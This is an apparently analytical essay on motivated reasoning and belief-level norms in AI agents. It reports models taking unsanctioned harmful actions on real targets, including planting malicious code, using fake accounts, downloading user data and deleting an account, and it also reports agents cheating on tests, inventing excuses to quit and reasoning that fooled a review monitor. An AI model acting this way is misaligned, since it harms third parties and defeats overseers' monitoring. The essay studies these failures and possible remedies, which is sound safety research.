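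Anthropic concludes that at least one of two contradictory answers cannot be an honest report of the model's beliefs. That seems too quick, because the belief may have changed between the questions. The second question contained no information about the target, so it should not have changed a well-formed estimate. But motivated reasoning would lower an estimate when someone points out that it is inconvenient, so each answer could have been sincere when the model gave it.

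The activations gave only weak evidence. One tool describes in ordinary language what a set of activations seems to represent. Its descriptions indicated that something was real at 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated. Another tool compares activations with those that usually come before a particular word. It found traces of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences about the simulation, compared with 8.2 per cent in similar text, although the model had written no such hedges.

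Of the model's answers that called its actions harmless, 4 per cent produced stable descriptions of rationalising, such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that these descriptions may only summarise the text, because the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated. The first tool can also produce false output.

Even the internal signals that the situation was real may not be suppressed beliefs. The model was handling output from real services, and its activations could carry that information without the model using it. To test whether the signals meet Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition, the researchers would have to change them and see whether the model's decisions changed.

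### The British investigation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had its own incident with Mythos 5 in July. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

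In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed this run with simulated tools. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. With about four of these added, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it was allowed to resume the task instead, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16. Adding a section that read "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 samples.

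This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one unambiguous line was enough. The difference may be due to where the information appeared. Anthropic put its line in the latest output the model had read, while the British researchers put theirs in a long summary. The scope reminders had also lost much of their effect within three turns.

Five of the other six models in this comparison, including two from OpenAI, showed the same gap between answers and actions. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all of them Anthropic's.

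Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may have generalised better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks. On that view, the model knew how to judge such an attack when asked but did not apply that judgment while it worked, so it was not concealing a belief. This resembles the fragmented beliefs that some philosophers attribute to people. It also fits the researchers' finding that, depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

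The same researchers nevertheless think that Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that he was an AI agent because his project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who used such an assistant would also have that file. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. Every invalid argument, from any model, supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

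The last point is weaker evidence than it looks. The maintainer was real, so a model that had reached the wrong conclusion for any reason would have had to defend it with bad arguments that all pointed the same way. The comparison with weaker models is better evidence, though it shows an unusual bias more clearly than its cause.

### A judgment on Mythos 5

A simple lie is the least likely of the three explanations. It would require a settled belief that the internet was real, and the private notes, the contradictory answers and the activations contain only hints of one. Anthropic also found no attempt to conceal evidence of the attack. Some answers to the researchers may still have been lies.

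The claim that Mythos 5 read its evidence with a bias is well supported, and its estimates moved in a convenient direction under questioning. But a biased belief doesn't explain the attack very well, because the model continued at the same rate when it said that its target might be real. An accepted premise explains this better, since the model seems to have continued as long as a simulation remained possible, with little regard to how probable it was.

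In a later set of simulated exercises, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82 per cent of runs, each time claiming that the situation was fake in some way. In about three-quarters of these runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people were bots or actors. An agent that did not care whether its premise was true would not need to keep revising it like this. Most likely, then, the model acted on a premise supplied by its prompt and also reasoned in a biased way whenever something cast doubt on that premise. However, these exercises were in fact simulated, so the model's conclusion was correct in them.

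### Acting on a 5 per cent chance

If 5 per cent had been Mythos 5's sincere estimate, and a reasonable one, the model would have broken no rule about honesty or belief. Whether it should have gone ahead depends on the threshold rule for action.

If the target is real with probability *r*, that rule permits an attack only if the harm of hitting a real target is less than (1 − *r*)/*r* times the benefit of hitting a simulated one.

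| Stated chance that the target is real | Attack only if the harm is less than this many times the benefit |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 99 |
| 2 per cent | 49 |
| 5 per cent | 19 |
| 10 per cent | 9 |
| 25 per cent | 3 |

The benefit of the attack was one more solved exercise in a test of the model's abilities, and the harm was malicious code running on strangers' computers. Attacking at a 5 per cent risk of hitting real people would make sense only if the harm were less than 19 times the benefit, or less than 99 times at a 1 per cent risk. The harm seems greater than that, so lowering the estimate to 1 or 2 per cent doesn't justify the model's decision. Even a perfectly calibrated agent that attacked whenever it put the risk at 5 per cent would hit real people once in every 20 attacks. The model could also have stopped, or tested whether the internet was real, losing little either way.

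Mythos 5's defence in the same replay was that it was only about to register an account, which was not itself the harmful act, and that it would give up if it met identity checks that looked genuine. This defence is somewhat convincing for that single step. But in the original run, when the model needed a phone number to register an email address, it took hundreds of actions trying to find one.

A rule requiring the model to report its 5 per cent estimate would not have helped, because nobody was there to read the report. A rule against biased reasoning might have raised the estimate, but the decision was already wrong at 5 per cent. Mythos 5 most clearly broke a rule about what an agent may take for granted when it acts.

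### The research model

The research model, which Anthropic considers roughly as capable as Mythos 5, made a much more serious effort to check whether its environment was real. After its target shut down, it spent about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) testing the internet it could reach, and concluded that it was inside a replica. It found that security certificates matched the genuine ones, but some replies came back implausibly fast.

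Fresh copies of the model read 66 per cent of this evidence as a sign that the system was real, while the model itself had read only 31 per cent that way. This comparison is fairer than the one for Mythos 5 because the model was discussing whether the system was real at the time. In replays of the same period, it concluded 75 per cent of the time that it was in a simulation.

The model's actions also depended on whether it concluded that the situation was real. Late in the run, it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking it. In July, Anthropic had treated this as an encouraging sign. When the researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. It always backed off if they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never did if they began it with a statement that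 the situation was simulated.

Motivated belief is the best explanation here. When the researchers gave the model only unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet, it interpreted the evidence correctly and left the real targets alone, but it always went looking for simulated ones. When they told it that it could end a broken task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of losing its target. The motive was apparently the wish to finish, or the lack of any permitted way to stop without finishing. This is the clearest evidence from any of the incidents that changing the incentives changes the behaviour, although the researchers did not report whether doing so also changed how the model interpreted its evidence.

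When the researchers asked the model about its bias, all of its answers admitted at least some, 60 per cent admitted it fully, and 28 per cent went on to conclude that the internet was real. These admissions call for some caution, because the question stated the accusation outright and models tend to agree with the people they talk to. But Mythos 5 admitted bias in only about 23 per cent of its answers about its own run, so that tendency alone doesn't guarantee an admission.

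### Opus 4.7 and the early Opus 4.6

Opus 4.7 noted in its reasoning that the website and its users were real. When asked, it said 89 per cent of the time that the company was real and 75 per cent of the time that it had authorisation to access the system. Its apparent grounds for claiming authorisation were that the company had the right name and that the model could reach the site from the exercise network.

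The model seems to have accepted the premise that it had permission and never examined it. In replays of key moments, it questioned this premise only 1.5 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked who exactly had given permission, it conceded in every case that it had none, so the belief was probably not based on much evidence.

The replays support this reading. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years made no difference, since the model already accepted that. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut how often it engaged with the site from about 69 to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining engagement was only reading. An explicit prohibition in the user's message stopped the engagement altogether. So the model, unlike Mythos 5, responded to ordinary evidence against its premise, but it didn't look for any.

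When the researchers asked what the system was, Opus 4.7 gave an average probability of 25 per cent that it belonged to a real company unconnected with the exercise. At that probability, attacking is worthwhile only if the harm to such a company would be less than three times the benefit of attacking a system that was part of the exercise. The model downloaded data belonging to the system's users and deleted an account.

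The early version of Opus 4.6 is harder to judge because Anthropic has examined it in less depth. It never called its surroundings simulated, but in its reasoning it treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise 87 per cent of the time and never raised the question of authorisation. It had tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in the harness prevented it. These attempts are evidence against a strong wish to succeed, and make it more likely that the model was working from a premise it had not examined.

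### Independent checks and a dissenting view

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which built the models, and other language models graded much of it. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, for an independent investigation with access to staff and a wide range of transcripts. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR in October, is separate from that investigation and relies solely on a report that Anthropic wrote in August.

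Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, draws a different lesson from this summer's incidents at several AI companies and at AISI. He told Scientific American that people had lumped together quite different failures, and that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored".

He is right that the harm didn't depend on what the models believed. A sealed network would have prevented Anthropic's incidents whichever explanation is correct, as the company says, and its newer monitors, which block attempts to leave a sandbox, reliably catch this behaviour. But biased reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested another monitor that reviews a model's reasoning and actions afterwards. It flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. When the researchers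 removed the reasoning and showed it only the messages, actions and results, it flagged about 50 per cent.

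## Could belief-level norms be enforced, and at what cost?

A developer who wants to stop biased reasoning can't rely on a monitor that finds such reasoning persuasive. She can instead change what training rewards, by scoring a model's stated probabilities or by rewarding it for admitting that a task is impossible. She could also train it on documents that teach it what to believe, or build a separate system that has no stake in what it predicts.

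### Scoring confidence against outcomes

Developers who use reinforcement to improve a model's reasoning usually give every right answer the same reward, whether the model was sure or guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier penalty. Their model stated a confidence *q* with each answer, and earned 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the answer was right and −*q*² if it was wrong. For an answer with a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

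*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*²

This is highest, at *p*², when *q* equals *p*. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right.

A heavier penalty can backfire. If the penalty were three times as large, the most a model could expect from an answer would be *p* − 3*p*(1 − *p*), which is −0.33 when *p* is 0.3. It could avoid that loss by giving an answer it knew to be wrong, with zero confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking and reports it on ordinary question sets when the rewards allowed it. Rewards that met the paper's mathematical conditions, as the original one does, resisted it.

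Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions, some of which lacked the paragraphs needed to answer them. On similar questions, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.03 after their method. Accuracy was similar, at 63.0 and 62.1 per cent respectively. On six other sets of questions, ordinary reinforcement learning widened the gap from 0.40 to 0.46, while their method narrowed it to 0.21.

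This improvement takes little work, but those questions gave the model no stake in one answer over another. Suppose a wish to finish raises the biased coding agent's credence that its fix works from 0.2 to 0.6. The scoring rule then raises its average penalty by (0.6 − 0.2)² = 0.16, which will deter the bias only if the agent gains less than that by finishing early. The developer also needs to find out whether the fix worked, perhaps from tests that the agent never sees.

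Scoring can strengthen a bad habit if the training cases are unrepresentative. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and a model could get a perfect score in them by always giving a probability of 1 that its surroundings are simulated. Mythos 5 may have had this habit. To teach a model to tell simulated surroundings from real ones, the developer would have to include real ones in training, with safeguards in case the model guessed wrong.

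### Rewarding a model for accepting failure

Another approach is to remove the motive for the bias. Anthropic has made ordinary training tasks impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. An agent trained this way has less to gain from deciding that a prohibition doesn't apply or that a failed test was a fluke.

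Anthropic tested the effect by continuing training in two ways from the same checkpoint, saved midway through reinforcement learning. It used 12 simulated scenarios that tend to bring out biased reasoning, and another model scored the results from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The mean score fell from 5.2 at the checkpoint to 2.8 in the version trained with more of these alignment environments, and to 4.1 in the released Mythos 5.

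Anthropic had early versions of a few such environments when it trained Mythos 5, but it doubted their quality. It had weak evidence that they made the model lazier and little evidence that they helped, and it wasn't confident that it could predict their other effects. It trained one version of the model with them and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on the alignment tests of the time, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers that release a mistake and no longer thinks the environments made the model much lazier.

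The decision was reasonable given the evidence Anthropic had, but that evidence was lopsided because employees notice a lazy model within a day, while the company had not been tracking biased reasoning closely. Developers will tend to favor usability over a belief-level norm if nobody measures whether models follow it.

The comparison covers only twelve scenarios. The released version's training also penalized unnecessary clarifying questions, so the environments may not explain the whole difference. A model that has learned not to ask questions may have to settle more of its doubts by itself.

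Baum raises a more general worry that agents able to tell alignment training from ordinary task training may learn to respect safety rules only in situations that resemble alignment training. The scenarios in Anthropic's test involve narrow tasks with clear prohibitions, much like the environments that lowered the score, so the improvement could be smaller elsewhere.

Rewarding an agent for declaring a task impossible can also give it a motive to conclude that the task is impossible. When Anthropic looked through Mythos 5's training for milder forms of biased reasoning, 18.6 per cent of the flagged episodes involved inventing an excuse to give up, while 10.5 per cent involved explaining away a failure, for example by dismissing a failing test as an unrelated "flake".

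Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, models a remedy in which the developer checks some of these reports and pays nothing for false ones. Suppose that honest work on a solvable task is worth 0.8 after the cost of the effort, that concealed cheating is worth 0.6 on average, and that reporting an impossible task earns 0.7. If the agent has a credence *w* that the task is impossible, and the developer checks a share *s* of reports, the expected payoffs are:

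- Honest work: 0.8(1 − *w*)
- Report: 0.7[1 − *s*(1 − *w*)]
- Concealed cheating: 0.6

| Share of reports checked | What pays best |
|---|---|
| None | Honest work until *w* reaches 0.125, then reporting |
| 19 per cent | Honest work until *w* reaches 0.25, then reporting |
| 50 per cent | Honest work until *w* reaches 0.25, concealed cheating until 0.71, then reporting |

Without checks, the agent gives up on tasks that it thinks it could probably solve. With too many checks, an honest report becomes risky whenever the agent is unsure, and cheating is more rewarding. A developer would have to find a suitable number of checks by trial and error, because she doesn't know how much her agent gains by cheating undetected. The model also assumes that the agent's credence is sound, but an agent that wants to give up could talk itself into a higher *w*.

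### Teaching beliefs through documents

A developer could instead train a model on thousands of documents that treat some useful claim as true, such as that tests which fail late in a task are as likely to be right as those which fail early. Slocum and colleagues showed that models can hold beliefs implanted this way even when challenged. That is a drawback because a belief-level norm requires a model to change its mind when the evidence changes, and a belief that survives every argument violates the norm even if it is true. Training on such documents also gives the model a conclusion without obviously improving how it reaches others.

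Documents that teach a model beliefs may be more useful for testing its motives. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, used them to teach models what their grader and another authority, such as users or the law, each favored. They then tracked which one the models tended to satisfy as reinforcement learning continued. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model, and could not reproduce their result, so it may depend on how a model was trained.

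A similar test could look for motivated reasoning. One copy of a coding agent would learn from documents saying that graders reward finished tasks, and another from documents saying that graders reward accurate reports. Both would then read the same log, which includes a failed test. If only the first copy called the failure a fluke, its belief about what graders reward would be the likely cause.

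### A predictor with no stake

These methods all try to keep an agent's stake in an outcome from distorting its beliefs. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed building a system that has no stake. Their Scientist AI would explain the world and give the probabilities of possible answers but pursue no goals. People could use it for research, or to block an agent's actions when the probability of harm was too high.

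Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, developed the theory of its central component, the Predictor. The design has four parts:

1. Convert the source material into statements that separate observations from claims. A test log would count as an observation. A coding agent's message about it would become "the agent said that the failure was a fluke".
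2. Train the Predictor to estimate how probable statements are, given a starting set of probabilities and this fixed body of data. When someone has made a claim, one of the explanations it considers must be that the claim is true, so that it learns to judge claims instead of just imitating them.
3. Never reward the Predictor for what happens as a result of its predictions.
4. Before releasing an answer, have a separate program ask the Predictor how much the release would raise the risk of a specified harm, and withhold the answer if the risk is too high.

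The ban on rewarding consequences is the part most relevant to motivated reasoning. A coding agent gains something by concluding that its fix works, but the Predictor would gain nothing from either conclusion. Bengio and colleagues call its answers honest in the sense of "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic", which is largely a belief-level standard. The answers can still be wrong if the data are limited or the starting probabilities are bad.

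They also prove that the probability of training producing a dangerous Predictor is at most *C* × *R*. A Predictor is dangerous if it would raise the risk of the specified harm too far even with the safeguard in place. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any given level of training error before training starts, and *C* is an upper bound on the factor by which training can increase that share.

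Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, because a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm consistently across many questions. They imagine a harm that requires 10,000 specific errors, each of which 1 per cent of Predictors would make. If the errors were independent, only one Predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all. But errors with a common cause are not independent, and a single tendency to underrate one kind of harm could produce thousands of them. The theorem doesn't assume independence. It leaves *C* and *R* to be estimated, and Bengio and colleagues concede that neither can be computed directly in practice.

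Much of the design also hasn't been built yet. Bengio and colleagues specify what the step that sorts observations from claims must achieve, but they don't provide a finished algorithm for it. They acknowledge that the Predictor might carry information that it can't express in sentences, so the problem of latent knowledge is only partly solved. The guarantee also covers only the Predictor, not an agent that uses its forecasts to complete a task, which would again have a stake in the outcome.

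Nejati-Mehr and colleagues object to calling such a system honest. People rely on an alarm clock but don't feel betrayed when it fails to ring, because they never trusted it as they would a person. The critics tie honesty to trust, so they apply it only to systems that it is appropriate to treat as persons, and a person must at least be an agent. Bengio and colleagues base their safety argument on the Predictor not being an agent, so on this view they can't also base it on honesty. The critics suggest speaking of reliability instead, as one would with a calculator.

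That seems right if honesty depends on trust, but it changes little about what engineers would have to build. It also suggests that belief-level norms apply to more systems than honesty does. We can require a calculator to be accurate, and a forecasting system to be well calibrated and unaffected by what people want to hear, without supposing that either could be sincere.

### Measuring bias without training against the measurement

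If developers penalise a model for what its chain of thought or a probe shows, training may teach it to hide a bias rather than remove it, which can make that evidence less informative. A belief-level norm may therefore work better as a standard for evaluating models than as a direct training target. Developers would reward good conduct and accurate forecasts, and separately measure biased reasoning with tests they keep out of training.

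Anthropic's newest models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, average 1.7 and 1.6 on the biased-reasoning test. The company attributes the improvement to training changes it made independently of that test, which makes the scores more credible. If it had trained the models to lower this score, they might only have learned to write reasoning that the grader liked.

OpenAI already keeps some monitoring separate from training. According to Hochberg, it leaves rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a training sample. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models have little control over their written reasoning. That makes the reasoning more useful as evidence, but training on it could make it less so.

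Keeping a test completely separate is hard, though. Hochberg points out that choosing which version of a model to release is also a form of selection, and his independent monitor plays no part in that choice. But a developer gains very little from measuring bias if she ignores the result. She could delay a release after a bad score, look for the cause in the training tasks, and write new scenarios before testing the next version.

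Testing costs far less than training, but detecting small biases takes many runs. Anthropic ran each of its 12 scenarios five times, for 60 runs per model. Suppose a coding agent accepts a broken fix in 50 per cent of runs when it is nearly finished and in 40 per cent when it has just started. With 60 runs of each kind, the standard error of the difference is about 9 percentage points, so a real 10-point bias could easily look like chance. Reducing the error to 2 points would take about 1,200 runs of each kind.

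### Favoured opinions, false premises and outside checks

A developer who can shape how a model forms beliefs might use that power to instil favoured opinions. This could do more lasting damage than controlling what the model says, because the model's statements might then match its beliefs, leaving no mismatch for probes like those of Hollinsworth and colleagues to detect.

The usual reply is that a belief-level norm should govern how a model weighs evidence without naming the conclusion. For example, the rule "Give a failed test the same weight whoever wrote the code" doesn't imply that any particular fix works. Outsiders can check whether a model follows such a rule by changing which side the evidence supports. If a model accepts a weak study that supports one party's policy but rejects an equally weak study that supports the opposing party's, it is biased, whichever party is right. A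 truthfulness rule offers less protection here, because somebody has to decide which statements are true before enforcing it.

Bengio and colleagues add another safeguard by recording contested claims as facts about who said what. People who disagree about whether torture is wrong can still agree that a certain person said it was. But somebody has to decide which sources count as observations, what data to include and which starting probabilities to use. A neutral rule can still produce slanted beliefs if one company chooses all the evidence. Bengio and colleagues grant that a developer could steer the results by engineering the starting probabilities or the data, and their guarantee does not cover this.

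A belief-level norm does not forbid reasoning from false premises, which answers another objection, that inquiry needs them. To prove that the square root of 2 is irrational, a mathematician assumes that it is rational and derives a contradiction. She accepts the premise without believing it.

This distinction is hard to apply. A grader who reads "suppose the failure is a fluke" can't tell from that line whether the agent is exploring a possibility or has reached a conclusion. If the grader penalises the line, the agent may stop considering flukes, even though some failures are flukes. It is safer to judge what the agent ends up relying on.

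The freedom to suppose things also needs a limit once an agent acts. During training, Mythos 5 decided to pay for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox. It was right, but Anthropic still found the reasoning concerning because a model may not be able to tell reliably when its surroundings are real.

Belief-level norms are harder to enforce because outsiders can check an AI's statements more easily than its beliefs. A programmer can run the code to check a coding agent's claim that its fix works, but she can't replay the agent's reasoning from a chosen point or inspect its activations unless the developer lets her. Anthropic's researchers could do both, and they still sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. Enforcement may also get harder, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several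 properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

Some tests of belief don't require privileged access. Anyone who can run a model can show it the same log with different stakes and compare its answers, or score its stated probabilities against what happens. For tests that do require privileged access, outsiders need arrangements like Anthropic's agreement with METR. Hochberg goes further and proposes that developers report incidents, the fixes they applied and independent checks of the results to an independent body, because developers otherwise hold all the evidence needed to judge whether a fix worked.

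### The four answers compared

The four possible rules differ in which failures they catch and in what somebody has to observe to apply them.

| What the rule governs | Catches | Misses | Requires us to observe | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements only | Lies and missing hedges | Sincere reports of biased beliefs; harmful acts that the agent never reports | What the agent says and what it believes | May reward convenient beliefs |
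| Statements and their accuracy | False reports, whatever the agent believed | Bad reasoning behind a true report; falsehoods that nobody can check; unreported acts | What the agent says and the facts | Silence and empty hedging; somebody must decide what is true |
| Belief formation | Discounting evidence for convenience, with or without a report | Lies by an agent with sound beliefs; reckless acts on a sound estimate | How the agent reads the same evidence when its stake changes, and how its forecasts turn out | Concealed bias, if developers train against the signs of it; favoured opinions |
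| What the agent takes for granted when it acts | Acting on an unchecked premise, whatever the agent believes | False reports; premises that nobody thought to restrict | What the agent does and which premises its actions depend on | Needless delay; loopholes |

A rule on statements alone works best when a person makes the final decision and has time to think. If the biased agent had to write, "One test failed, and I think it was a fluke," the programmer could disagree and rerun the test herself. The agent would still be biased, but its bias would do little harm. The rule's weakness is that the agent has to judge for itself what counts as a lie. In *Trilemma*, one agent noticed that describing another participant as well suited to a task would be a contradiction, then reasoned that this description was truthful. An agent that reasons like this can break an honesty rule while believing it has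 followed it.

A rule that requires assertions to be accurate as well as sincere works well where facts are easy to check. If a shop's sales assistant says a laptop runs for ten hours, a customer can time it, and the shop can be held to that figure. Nobody has to examine the assistant's beliefs, and the shop can't excuse itself by saying the assistant was sincere. The rule is much weaker for a claim in a research report that nobody will check for years.

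The case for governing belief formation is strongest when an agent works for hours without anyone reading its output. One convenient inference early on can affect hundreds of later decisions, most of which the agent will never report. A rule on statements would apply only when the agent reports its results, if at all. A developer who finds and removes a bias toward such inferences beforehand prevents all the resulting errors, including those no checker would have thought to look for. Checking reported answers, or screening training data for answers that break a rule, is no substitute. Koghuashvili found that motivated reasoning can spread through data that contains no such answers.

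Enforcing a rule about what an agent takes for granted requires little effort. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave coding agents a test that contradicted their instructions about what the software should do. In the conditions compared in the study, five of the seven models cheated in 88 per cent of episodes, often after reasoning that the tests were "the source of truth". The experimenters then added one sentence stating which instruction took priority. No model cheated in the next 280 episodes, and in 279 of them the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict. The experimenters did not have to find out what the models believed or retrain them.

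But the experimenters knew in advance which two instructions would conflict. The people who set up Mythos 5's exercise didn't know that its internet connection was real, so they had no reason to write the sentence that might have stopped it. Such rules are therefore most useful when they cover a whole class of actions, such as requiring an agent to confirm that it has permission before entering any system its instructions don't name. That rule would slow down some legitimate work, but it would apply even to an agent that sincerely believed the system was simulated.
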